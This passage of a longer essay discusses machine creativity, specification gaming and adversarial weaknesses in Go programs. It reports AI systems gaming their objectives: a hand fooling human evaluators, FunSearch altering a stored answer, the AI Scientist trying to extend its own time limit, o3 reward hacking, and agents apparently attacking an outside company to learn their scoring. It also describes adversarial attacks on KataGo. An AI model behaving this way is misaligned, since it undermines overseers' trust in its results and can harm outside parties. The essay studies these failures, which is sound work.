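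Science has no equally simple measure. Krenn and Zeilinger suggest testing a proposed measure by giving a program everything physicists knew by 1904 and checking whether it identifies Einstein's photon hypothesis as remarkable. Boden likewise writes in her IAI essay that programs can easily change their own rules, but that judging which changes are worth keeping is hard. Programs that design engines can make this judgement themselves because engineers can state what a good engine is, but programs that evolve pictures often need a person to pick the best ones.

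### Where the disagreement is about words

Some philosophers would not call AlphaGo creative even if it could do all of this. Stokes and Paul hold in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency* that real creativity is an expression of agency. In *Attributing Creativity*, they argue that whether something is creative depends partly on the process that produced it.

A person who accepts this view can agree with every fact about Move 37 and expect the same moves from AlphaGo as someone who calls it creative, so their disagreement is about what the word should mean. Boden (2009) says in *Computer Models of Creativity* that whether computers could "really" be creative is a philosophical question with no clear answer. The choice of word can still affect, for example, who gets credit for a discovery, but it doesn't help anyone predict what a program will do next.

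Halina's point about general understanding can be tested by making a small change to the rules of Go. The change should weaken AlphaGo's play only slightly if it understood the game as a person does, but could ruin its play if its knowledge fits only the standard game. Anyone planning to use a learned system outside the conditions of its training needs to know which kind of knowledge it has, whatever they think about creativity.

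### Finding a move and inventing a game

Hassabis thinks Move 37 was only "a glimpse" of what AI might do. He wrote in March 2026 that true invention would mean creating a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go.

AlphaGo was given the legal moves of Go and a rule for deciding who had won, while the inventor of a game has to supply both. A program could generate thousands of new games in seconds by varying the size of the board or the scoring, but the difficulty is again in judging them.

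A program could measure part of a game's depth by learning to play it. In noughts and crosses, the program would soon stop improving, because two careful players always draw. In a deep game, later versions would keep beating earlier ones for a long time. But nobody has a comparable measure of elegance, or of whether a game is worth a lifetime of study.

Hassabis's test is also very hard to pass. Go has no known inventor, and people have been playing it for about 3,000 years. Nearly all human game designers would fail the test, so a machine that fails could still be as creative as most people.

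Some systems have moved a little in this direction. Hassabis reports that Google's AI co-scientist independently proposed a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing. Proposing a hypothesis is closer to invention than choosing a move, because there is no list of legal hypotheses. But the researchers had already found the answer, so the idea was at best P-creative, and the account comes from the company that built the system. AI has also recently proved some of Erdős's conjectures, but a person had posed those questions.

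Other programs have formed concepts or pursued goals of their own. Boden mentions AM, an early "automatic mathematician" that altered its own rules and arrived at ideas its code did not specifically contain, though people already knew some of them. Krenn and Zeilinger describe a program that learned to play Super Mario without seeing the score, by choosing the actions that taught it the most about the game. In effect, it set its own tasks, but its designers had chosen gaining information as the goal, and other people had made the game.

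None of these systems has created a subject that people study for its own sake, as they study Go. If one invented a new game, people might have to play it for decades to learn whether it stays interesting.

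## When does an unexpected solution solve the wrong problem?

An unexpected solution solves the wrong problem when it scores well on the stated objective but isn't what people wanted. The search that finds a brilliant move can also find a loophole, because it compares options only by their scores. AlphaGo played Move 37 because the positions after it had high value estimates. If its scoring had mistakenly counted some pointless arrangement of stones as a win, training would have steered it towards that arrangement just as readily.

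Even a small flaw in a score matters when the search is thorough. Suppose a score rates 9,999 of 10,000 possible plans correctly but gives the highest mark to the remaining one, which is useless. Someone picking at random would choose that plan 0.01% of the time, and someone relying on experience would probably never consider it. A program that compares all 10,000 plans would choose it every time. A score can therefore work well for years while people use it casually, then fail as soon as a machine maximises it.

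### Flawed scores and flawed environments

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means satisfying the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. Dharna and colleagues separate cases where the score is flawed from cases where the environment is flawed.

Researchers used a flawed score to train teams of units to fight in the video game StarCraft II. The score rewarded damage to enemy units, including their shields. Some enemies' shields grow back, so the trained units stopped finishing those enemies off. They let the shields recover and then attacked again, earning more reward each time.

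In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, the reward was reasonable but the simulator had bugs. Hiders earned reward for staying hidden and seekers for finding them. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. Hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that sent the ramps through the wall and out of the game.

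Distinguishing flaws in the environment from flaws in the score helps designers decide what to repair, but some cases fit both categories. Other StarCraft agents learned to run outside the area that the training software controlled, where the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. The researchers treated this as a flaw in the environment and changed the boundary, but they could also have treated it as a flaw in the score and withheld the reward whenever the built-in AI took over. The head-on attack that won DARPA's simulated dogfights is another borderline case, because it relied partly on perfect information that no real aircraft has.

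### The boat that never finished the race

A well-known case of specification gaming comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how OpenAI researchers included the game in a set of tests for programs that learn to race. Most people understand that the goal is to finish quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed a high score would mean a good race.

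The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the course has 40 targets worth 10 points each and takes two minutes to complete. A boat that hits every target and finishes earns 400 points. A boat that circles the lagoon every eight seconds earns 30 points per lap, so after two minutes it has 450 and can keep going.

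A few seconds of video show that the program wasn't racing at all, but anyone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that it raced better than people. Checking the score would not have helped, since the score was correct.

Dharna and colleagues point out that reading the reward rule would not have been enough to predict the problem. Giving points for targets along a route is a sensible way to encourage a boat to follow it. This fails only if the targets reappear and a few of them are close enough together for the boat to circle.

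DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as an example of a shaping reward, a reward for steps towards a goal. Such rewards make learning easier, but they can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that the designer gives every situation a fixed value and rewards only the change in value. If a boat's value is its distance along the course in metres, moving 200 metres forward earns 200 and drifting back the same distance loses 200. A full circle then earns nothing, which removes the incentive to stay in the lagoon. The method needs a good measure of progress, which is easy to find for a racecourse but much harder for a research project.

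### The hand that only seemed to grasp

If a written score misses the point, one remedy is to let people judge the behaviour directly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, tried this on Atari games and simulated robots, with no access to the games' scores. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains the procedure:

1. The program starts by acting at random.
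2. A person watches two short video clips of its behaviour and chooses the one that comes closer to the goal.
3. The system works out a reward that would best explain the person's choices so far.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the program on that reward, and the system asks the person about new pairs of clips where it is least certain which is better.

This worked well for a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define. A simulated robot learned one from about 900 choices that a person made in less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, but the resulting backflip was less elegant.

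In one case, a simulated hand was meant to learn to grasp an object, but the people judging its attempts saw the scene from only one camera. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, where it looked as if it was holding the object but was not.

The training explains the result without any intention to deceive, although OpenAI writes that such policies "trick the evaluators". People chose clips in which the hand overlapped the object on screen because these looked like progress, and training then made similar movements more likely. Covering an object is also much easier to learn than gripping it.

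The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. They could do this because they knew what a real grasp looks like and had a way to tell it from a false one. Without the lines, more feedback would probably have made things worse, because people rewarded the same behaviour each time they chose wrongly.

Systems that don't use reinforcement learning can game their objectives too. In 2020 Joel Lehman and colleagues published a collection of anecdotes from evolutionary computation, in which programs or designs change at random and the best-scoring ones survive. Dharna and colleagues, who include Lehman, call their collection a sequel. In one story from the 2020 collection, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in the 1990s. He wanted them to walk, so he selected those whose centre of mass moved fastest horizontally. The creatures that evolved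 were tall and rigid and simply fell over, which moved their high centre of mass a long way in a short time.

### What a picks-per-hour objective leaves out

A warehouse could run into the same problem with nothing wrong in its software. Imagine a system that plans the work at a picking station and has one objective, the number of items each worker picks per hour. It compares three plans, with these invented results:

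| Plan | Picks per hour | Injuries with time off work | Strain injuries without time off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change tasks every two hours | 240 | 20 | 30 |
| One task with regular breaks | 270 | 15 | 45 |
| One task all shift | 300 | 15 | 70 |

The injury figures are per 1,000 workers per year. The system chooses the third plan because it has the most picks. It would make the same choice if that plan's injury figure were 700, because the objective doesn't include strain injuries.

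Suppose the manager subtracts one point for each injury that leads to time off. The plans now score 220, 255 and 285, so the third still scores highest. It also looks safer than the first plan, because this measure doesn't count any of the extra strain injuries.

Counting every injury helps, but the result depends on the weight. If w is the number of points deducted per injury, the three scores are

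240 − 50w, 270 − 60w and 300 − 85w

The third plan is best if w is below 1.2, the second if w is between 1.2 and 3, and the first if w is above 3. The system can find the best plan for any weight, but it can't work out the right weight from the data. Someone has to decide how much output to give up to prevent an injury.

The manager could set a limit instead, such as no more than 50 strain injuries per 1,000 workers, and the second plan would then be chosen. Amazon's picking algorithm already works within limits such as shipping deadlines. But a planner can keep to an injury limit only if someone can predict how many injuries each plan will cause, and a simulator that models robots and shelves doesn't include injuries unless its designers add them.

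### What happened to workers in robotic warehouses

The evidence on warehouse robots and injuries is mixed, and it doesn't show an algorithm gaming its objective. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) found that robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. The data came from more than 140 Amazon warehouses, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

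George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) defines severe injuries as those that make people miss work, such as broken bones and bad falls. Non-severe injuries are sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, which often lead to lighter duties but not missed work. Severe injuries fell, probably because robots take over much of the heavy lifting and long walks. Non-severe injuries rose, most sharply at busy times such as Prime Day and the winter holidays.

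These percentages alone don't show whether the total number of injuries rose or fell. If severe and less severe injuries were equally common to begin with, the total would rise by about 18%. It would fall only if severe injuries had been nearly twice as common. Even then, a warehouse manager would have to weigh the additional strained wrists against the broken legs avoided.

Burtch and colleagues attribute the rise in non-severe injuries at least partly to a faster pace of work. They also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Those in robotic warehouses described the job as "not physically exhausting" but more repetitive, and some reported having to pick two to three times as many items per hour as workers elsewhere. These posts fit the explanation, though people who write about their jobs online may not be typical.

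A coalition of unions reached a different conclusion about serious injuries. OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites the coalition's figure of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, 54% higher than at the company's other sites. Different definitions could explain part of the conflict. If the coalition counted injuries that lead to lighter duties as serious, its figure would include many that Burtch and colleagues class as non-severe.

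*The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, accuses Amazon of knowingly putting speed before safety. It states that in 2023 Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average, and that in each of the past seven years their workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as those in the rest of the industry. Both figures can be true because Amazon is large enough to raise the average. For example, if half of all warehouse workers were at Amazon and had 6 injuries per 100 people, while the other half had 3, the average would be 4.5. Amazon's rate would be 33% above that average and double the rate elsewhere.

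The report's most relevant evidence comes from two internal studies at Amazon. Project Soteria, which began in 2020, examined Amazon's temporary pandemic policies of not disciplining workers for missing speed targets and giving them more time off. The team found that both policies lowered injury risk, and it asked to keep them. Senior leaders refused, citing concern about "negatively impacting rate/productivity" and late deliveries. They later told the team to look for ways to maximise productivity without increasing injuries.

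ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* describes the second study, Project Elderwand, which looked at workers who pick items from robotic shelves. In 2021 the team calculated how many times per shift a worker could repeat the same movements before the risk of back injury became too high. According to the Senate committee, Amazon tested how a limit on these repetitions would affect customers and then decided against the limit.

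Amazon rejects the report and calls the Soteria paper "analytically unsound". A company spokesperson said that an internal team had reviewed Soteria's findings and "determined they weren't valid", according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*. She described Elderwand as a trial of very short breaks that didn't work. She also pointed to recent declines in the company's injury rates, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Ignored Its Own Worker Safety Studies, Senate Report Says* (2024).

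Amazon's answer about Elderwand doesn't settle the dispute, because the committee agrees that the short breaks had no effect on injuries. It objects that Amazon used them instead of limiting repetitions. One of the injury comparisons in Amazon's reply also misses the issue. Its rate of 6.3 against an industry average of 9.7 is for courier and express delivery, so it is little help in judging the risk to people who pick from robotic shelves.

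The committee's report has limits too, because the committee wanted new laws and relied heavily on workers who chose to come forward. It says it had to, because Amazon produced only 285 documents in eighteen months. Soteria's results are harder to interpret because it compared policies during a pandemic, when much else was changing in warehouses.

None of this evidence suggests that the picking algorithm, or any other learned system, discovered a harmful way to raise output. The committee says that Amazon uses automated systems to start disciplinary procedures against workers who fall behind, but people set the required pace. If its account is right, the company's leaders knew about the trade-off between speed and injuries and made a choice. In specification gaming, by contrast, designers get something they did not want. A planner that maximised picks per hour could still do similar harm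 without anyone choosing it, because it would treat whatever pace people had set as acceptable.

### Language models that game their tests

Dharna and colleagues conclude that large language models haven't ended specification gaming, even though learning from a vast amount of human writing might make them less likely to misunderstand what people want. They also conclude that the knowledge gained from this writing can help systems find new loopholes.

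In a project called Motif, researchers trained a program to play the dungeon game NetHack, rewarding it based on a language model's judgments of what looked like progress. The task was to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The program succeeded in 40% of attempts, far more often than earlier methods, but it had never left the first level. It had learned to kill and eat a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which make every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance. Sooner or later a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the software recorded a success. Earlier programs had not found this loophole, probably because they explored the game less well.

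Language models can also influence other models that judge their work. A system called ACES used one model to write programming puzzles and another to label the skills each puzzle required, with the goal of covering every combination of ten skills. When the system started with only three examples, the first model began adding comments that described simple code as needing advanced techniques. The second model copied those descriptions into its labels, so the collection looked varied when it was not. The researchers fixed this by removing the comments before the second model labeled the code.

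When a system's output is a program, it may be able to change the test itself. FunSearch, which helped mathematicians with the cap set problem, once produced code that found where the computer stored the correct answer and altered that answer to make the task easier. This doesn't cast doubt on the cap set result, because anyone can check a finished set for three points on a line. The AI Scientist, a system that runs its own machine-learning experiments, had a two-hour limit per experiment. After one experiment ran out of time, the system tried to raise the limit to four hours instead of making its code faster.

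*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI's model o3 tried to game the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1% of attempts at a larger set of software tasks. METR thought the difference might be partly because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. A single overall rate would mean little when the results vary this much between tasks, and o3's figures may not apply to newer models.

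The consequences can also reach beyond the test. METR (August 2026) reported that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked an outside company's systems, apparently in large part to learn how the evaluation scored them.

### Do better objectives solve the problem?

One could reply that all these systems did what people told them, so people should write better objectives. This often works once someone has found the flaw. The white lines fixed the grasping hand, and removing the comments fixed ACES.

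Removing an option is sometimes simpler than changing the score. Researchers from DeepMind and a Swiss university used reinforcement learning to control the magnetic coils that hold hot plasma inside a fusion reactor. The controller impressed the physicists by keeping the plasma stable for two seconds, but it used coils meant for another purpose. This put so much mechanical strain on the machine that the physicists asked the team never to do it again. The team removed those coils from the controller's options and retrained it, and it succeeded without them.

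Like the Diplomacy programs that left little margin for safety, the controller was not trained to avoid a risk that its reward left out. The engineers had never written the rule down because no engineer would have broken it. Luckily, the problem showed up as strain during an experiment that experts were watching, before anything broke.

A repair also fixes only the loophole people have found. In the first version of the hide-and-seek game, the playing area had no edges, so the hiders grabbed a wall and kept running away with it. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for leaving the area. The agents then developed the kind of strategies the researchers had hoped for, such as barricading doors, but they later discovered box-surfing too.

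OpenAI suggested three broader remedies after the CoastRunners experiment, each with a weakness:

- **Learning from demonstrations.** A program that copies people would finish the race, because people do. But AlphaGo's imitation network also copied people, and it gave Move 37 a probability of one in ten thousand. Copying removes many loopholes along with many discoveries.
- **Human feedback.** Even a little might have stopped the boat from circling. The grasping hand, which OpenAI reported six months later, showed that feedback is only as good as what people can see and understand.
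- **Learning from similar tasks.** A program trained on many racing games might infer that finishing usually matters. OpenAI warned that it might also learn from games with a small penalty for leaving the road that doing so is never serious, even where it could kill someone.

Testing a system before use can miss a problem if the system behaves differently under test. Dharna and colleagues retell a case from 2001 in which Claus Wilke and colleagues studied small computer programs that copied themselves and mutated. The researchers wanted to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. They tested each mutant separately and discarded any that copied faster than their parents, but the population sped up anyway. Some mutants had evolved to stop copying when they received the inputs used in the test, so they passed and copied quickly afterwards. These programs were far too simple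 to understand that they were being tested. The filter removed every fast mutant except those that happened to be slow during the test, so those mutants spread.

Better objectives are enough only if designers can eventually fix all the flaws. In Go there are few, because winning is the whole goal. For harder tasks, Dharna and colleagues draw on an argument by Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman that any fixed objective will mislead, because the steps that lead to a great discovery often don't look like progress towards it. That argument concerns ambitious goals such as scientific breakthroughs, which a warehouse doesn't need. But its managers want several things at once, including fast deliveries and healthy workers, and some of the harm takes months to appear. A strained back may not show up in a two-week trial, however carefully the managers chose what to measure.

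## Where do very strong narrow systems still fail?

Very strong narrow systems still fail in situations that rarely came up in their training, even when their objective is exactly right, as it is in Go. AlphaGo lost a game to Lee Sedol, and people have since beaten far stronger programs by steering them into a kind of position they misjudge.

### Lee's Move 78

AlphaGo had already won the match when game four began on 13 March 2016. Lee, playing white, was behind at move 78, when he wedged a stone between two black ones in the centre of the board. The professional Gu Li, who had not foreseen it, called it a "divine move".

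AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a mistake, but the program still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. The estimate collapsed only at move 87. Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol Finally Beat Google's AlphaGo at Go* reports that Hassabis first said on Twitter that the mistake was move 87, then corrected this to move 79.

AlphaGo did further damage to its position with a series of very bad moves from 87 to 101. According to one review of the game, Lee took the lead only around move 92. The program's objective ignored the margin of defeat, so once every move seemed to lose, that objective probably did little to favor sensible moves over desperate ones.

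Hurley's *Where does AlphaGo go now?* reports that DeepMind's team spent the next day looking for a bug and found none. Ioannis Antonoglou, a member of the team, told Hurley that the "bug" was Lee's clever move. In June 2016, Aja Huang, another member, said that the policy network had not guided the program to the right continuation and that the team had since fixed the weakness. His explanation fits the search's tendency to neglect moves with a low prior probability.

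Later analysis found a correct answer to Lee's wedge. AlphaGo had replied at K10, and a forum discussion, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, names the neighbouring point L10 as better. A post there from the day of the game mentions two live commentators who couldn't make the wedge work against correct play. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review that used KataGo, found that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead as black. Lee's move therefore had a correct answer that was hard to find, which is often the best that a player who is behind can manage.

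AlphaGo also made what Hassabis called a "bad mistake" early in game five, but still won the game. Michael Redmond suggested that it had missed a sequence called the tombstone squeeze. People learn to recognise the sequence by its shape, but it is long and difficult to calculate from scratch.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

KataGo has a serious weakness of its own, although it is much stronger than the AlphaGo that played Lee. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found it by training a second program, the adversary, whose only purpose was to beat KataGo. Their method differed from self-play in four ways:

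1. KataGo stayed fixed, so it could not learn from its losses.
2. The adversary started with a random network. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and finally the strongest version with more and more search.
3. During its own search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its internal settings.
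4. Only the adversary's moves became training data, so it learned to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.

The first adversary won through something close to a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, an area doesn't count as territory if any enemy stones remain in it, even stones that human players would agree are lost. The adversary left such stones in KataGo's area, and KataGo passed before removing them. Without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of these games. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing when a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in a new test.

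They trained a second adversary against this repaired version. It found a different weakness, which also worked against the original KataGo:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. More search clearly helps, although the last two rows are based on so few games that the difference between them could be chance.

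The weakness involves groups of stones that form a ring. In Go, a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, explains that KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers that estimate only one move before it loses the ring.

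The adversary is otherwise a poor Go player. Amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. The Elo scale can't represent this circle because it gives each player a single number.

People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs in the same way.

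The ring attack is itself an unexpected machine solution. Professionals and enthusiasts had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. People could have used the attack all along, which was also true of Libratus's overbets but not of the head-on gun attack in DARPA's simulator.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, from ring positions. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits per move. But after the researchers trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by attacking rings.

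In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues, who include several members of the same team, then tested three defences. They asked whether a defended program still made losing blunders that a person would avoid, and how much computation an attacker needed to cause them.

KataGo's developer made the first defence by training the network for more than another year. A new adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and *Adversarial policies in Go* reports a 27% win rate at 65,536 visits. The developer then added positions from these games to KataGo's training. Another adversary, using a larger, oblong ring, then won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

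The team also found a weakness unrelated to rings. In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones in a position where it would need to capture one back, but Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position, which blocks the recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a marker on each forbidden move. It still lost 91% of games to the attack at 512 visits, though more search made the attack less effective.

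The second defence was an arms race. For nine rounds, the team trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a plain-language account of the work, compares the process to cybersecurity. The final KataGo beat every adversary from earlier rounds, but the last adversary, trained after it, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Another adversary had no access to the intermediate versions and used less than 5% as much computing as the defended KataGo. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence had made attacks that use little computing much harder.

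For the third defence, the team changed the type of network. Most Go programs use a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbouring areas. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups, so the team trained a program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached the level of top human players but lost 78% of games to a new ring adversary at 65,536 visits.

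No defence in these tests fixed the weakness. The developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, noted that the successful attacks on the transformer and on the final KataGo of the arms race still targeted rings. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2025, but the newest KataGo network it tests is from May 2024, so a current one may do better. Beating every known attack would not be enough to show that it does, because earlier defended networks beat every known attack and then lost to a newly trained adversary.

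Tseng and colleagues think training against a large and varied enough collection of attacks might eventually work, because defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing. But the collection would be hard to produce, since finding attacks in their arms race took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

### Average and worst-case strength

A program's average strength over the games it usually plays can be much higher than its worst-case strength, which is how well it does when an opponent chooses the kind of game that suits it least.

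Suppose a program wins 99.9% of ordinary games but only 5% of games in which a large ring forms, and that a ring forms in one game out of 10,000. Its average win rate is

0.9999 × 99.9% + 0.0001 × 5% ≈ 99.89%

If it handled rings as well as everything else, the average would be 99.90%. Someone who tests the program over 10,000 games should expect about ten ordinary losses and one loss involving a ring, and there is a 37% chance that no ring will form at all. But if an opponent can produce a ring in 90% of games, the result is

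0.1 × 99.9% + 0.9 × 5% ≈ 14.5%

The program hasn't changed, only the mix of games.

Self-play trains a program on the positions that its own play reaches, and fixing this weakness would raise the average win rate by less than 0.01 percentage points. Small improvements in ordinary positions would raise it much more.

Self-play also makes the attack hard to discover, because both players use the same network. If that network rates rings as safe, it will rate the attacker's position as nearly lost for most of the game, so the attacker's search will avoid the moves that lead to the capture. An adversary with its own network and value estimate doesn't share this error, so it can learn from the games in which the capture works.

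Tseng and colleagues showed that the convolutional design isn't the cause of the weakness. They consider self-play a likely cause but haven't proved it. The rarity of ring positions in training can't be the whole explanation, because the defended networks had trained on many of them and still lost when the ring was larger or the stones inside it had a different shape. A human beginner who hears once that rings can be captured can apply the warning to all of them.

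### Chess puzzles that a single player misses

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess by self-play, has blind spots even when nobody is playing against it. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested it on puzzles that people had composed or collected because they confuse computers. Some were fortresses, where the weaker side can draw because the stronger side cannot break through. People can solve most such puzzles. With a million simulations per puzzle, AlphaZero solved about two puzzles in each of two small sets (11.76% of one and 3.64% of the other).

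The researchers then let AlphaZero start some of its self-play games from the puzzle positions, without telling it the solutions. After this training, it solved 76.47% of the first set and 96.23% of the second. AlphaZero was therefore able to learn these positions, but ordinary self-play had probably never produced them.

The system generalized poorly to new types of position. It solved 88% of the remaining puzzles after training on a random part of the second set, but only 12% when the researchers trained it on one type of position and tested it on another. The defended KataGo networks also struggled with new kinds of ring.

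In a second experiment, none of the programs could practise on the puzzles. The researchers trained a team of ten AlphaZero players, all using one network with an extra input that identified the player. Nine of them earned more reward for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate. The team played no more training games in total than a single AlphaZero did. Every player searched each puzzle separately, and a fixed rule compared the results and chose one player's move.

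The team solved more puzzles than the single AlphaZero. It was also 50 Elo points stronger in ordinary chess, partly because different players were better in different openings. That gap corresponds to scoring about 57% against the single AlphaZero. Zahavy and colleagues argue that chess is too large for any program to find perfect play, so each one develops a particular good style that has its own gaps. A program can therefore be inventive within its style and still miss ideas that a slightly different program would find.

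Variety explains only part of the gain, since the team's best player alone was 30 Elo points stronger than the single AlphaZero. But the researchers also saw a benefit from combining ordinary AlphaZero players that differed only in their random starting settings, so even programs trained the same way can miss different things.

A team has two limits. First, it may choose the wrong player's move. The researchers knew the solutions and could count how often at least one player found the right move, but the selection rule had to rely on the players' own search results, which can strongly favor a wrong move. Second, a team gains nothing where all its players make the same mistake. People have used the ring attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, which are separate programs, so a team of all five might still misjudge a doomed ring as safe.

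### Would anyone reach the rare cases?

One could object that few systems face an opponent who spends months searching for their weaknesses. Training the ring adversary took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about 2,200 days, and it required a copy of KataGo to practise on. The objection is mostly right for someone who uses KataGo to review their own games, because large rings seldom form unless someone sets out to make one, and a bad evaluation does the user little harm.

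The objection is much weaker where people can profit from a system's mistakes. Wang and colleagues mention automated financial trading, and it is also weaker for fraud detection, air combat and programs that bid for freight contracts. Only the first attacker has to search for the weakness. Once the ring attack was known, people could learn it from game records, and an attack developed on a public program can work against a private one with the same weakness.

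A warehouse has no opponent looking for weaknesses in its software, but the software runs so often that it can run into them by chance. A planner that makes a new schedule every minute makes 1,440 a day. If it fails badly in one situation out of 10,000, one warehouse will have about one failure a week, and a company with 50 such warehouses will have about seven a day. Rare situations may also occur together. A holiday rush or a blocked aisle can keep a building outside its usual conditions for hours, and rebuilding the floor can do so permanently. The learned routing system described earlier, for example, must be retrained for a map of a different size.

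A computer program can also find the rare cases where a system fails, without anyone intending it. If a company uses a program to search a million floor plans for the one with the least traffic predicted by a learned model, the search may well pick a plan whose traffic the model underestimates, just as it would exploit a flaw in a score.

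## Can people predict or learn the strategies of a stronger system?

People can't predict every move of a system that plays much better than they do, but they can often predict the result, many of the moves, and the limits of what the system can do. They can also learn from it. Professional Go players improved after strong programs became available, and in a small experiment four chess world champions learned to find more of AlphaZero's moves. It is less clear whether players learn to recognize when a borrowed strategy no longer works.

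### Why exact prediction fails

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the best-known argument about predicting a stronger player. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains it using the chess computer Deep Blue. The entry is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have known its moves in advance. But they knew it would play to win, and they could be more confident of the result than of any single move.

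Similarly, a taxi passenger in a strange city can't tell whether the driver will turn left or right at the next junction, but she expects to reach the airport because she knows where he is going and assumes he knows the way.

This kind of prediction requires knowing both the system's goal and its ability, and people can misjudge either. Before the match in Seoul, everyone knew that AlphaGo's goal was to win, but Lee Sedol expected to beat it 5–0 or 4–1 because he had underestimated how strong it had become.

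Arbital uses an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue to show that predicting moves and predicting results are different skills. In the example, a weak player facing Deep Blue estimates the probability of each legal move before Deep Blue moves. RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to her probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, yet she should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

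For example, suppose she gives a total probability of 2% on every turn to moves that look like blunders. RandomBlue then has about a 55% chance of playing at least one of them in 40 moves. When Deep Blue plays such a move, it is usually because it has found something she missed. She therefore has reason to worry when Deep Blue plays a move she thought unlikely, but should welcome one from RandomBlue.

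When Michael Redmond took Move 37 off his demonstration board, he treated it as a random error. Someone who already knew AlphaGo was the stronger player should have suspected the move was better than it looked.

That inference works only in positions where the system is stronger. In game four, AlphaGo's moves after Lee's wedge were as terrible as they looked. A spectator who had learned from game two to assume that every strange move was deep would have misread them. The same assumption would mislead anyone watching KataGo fail to defend a large ring of its stones that is in danger.

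A system can also be unpredictable without being good at its task. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) notes that a program may search among options that people find hard to think about and still be less competent than they are. He thinks most stories about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. The CoastRunners boat is a good example. It circled a lagoon instead of racing, which few people would have predicted, even though almost anyone could have finished the course.

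### What people can still predict

The argument rules out predicting all of a stronger player's moves, but not predicting most of them. AlphaGo Zero's network matched professionals' moves in 51% of positions, so a professional who predicted its move by asking "What would I play here?" would have been right about half the time.

Even a much better predictor would rarely get a long sequence entirely right. If errors are independent, the chance of predicting 100 moves in a row is the accuracy on one move raised to the power of 100.

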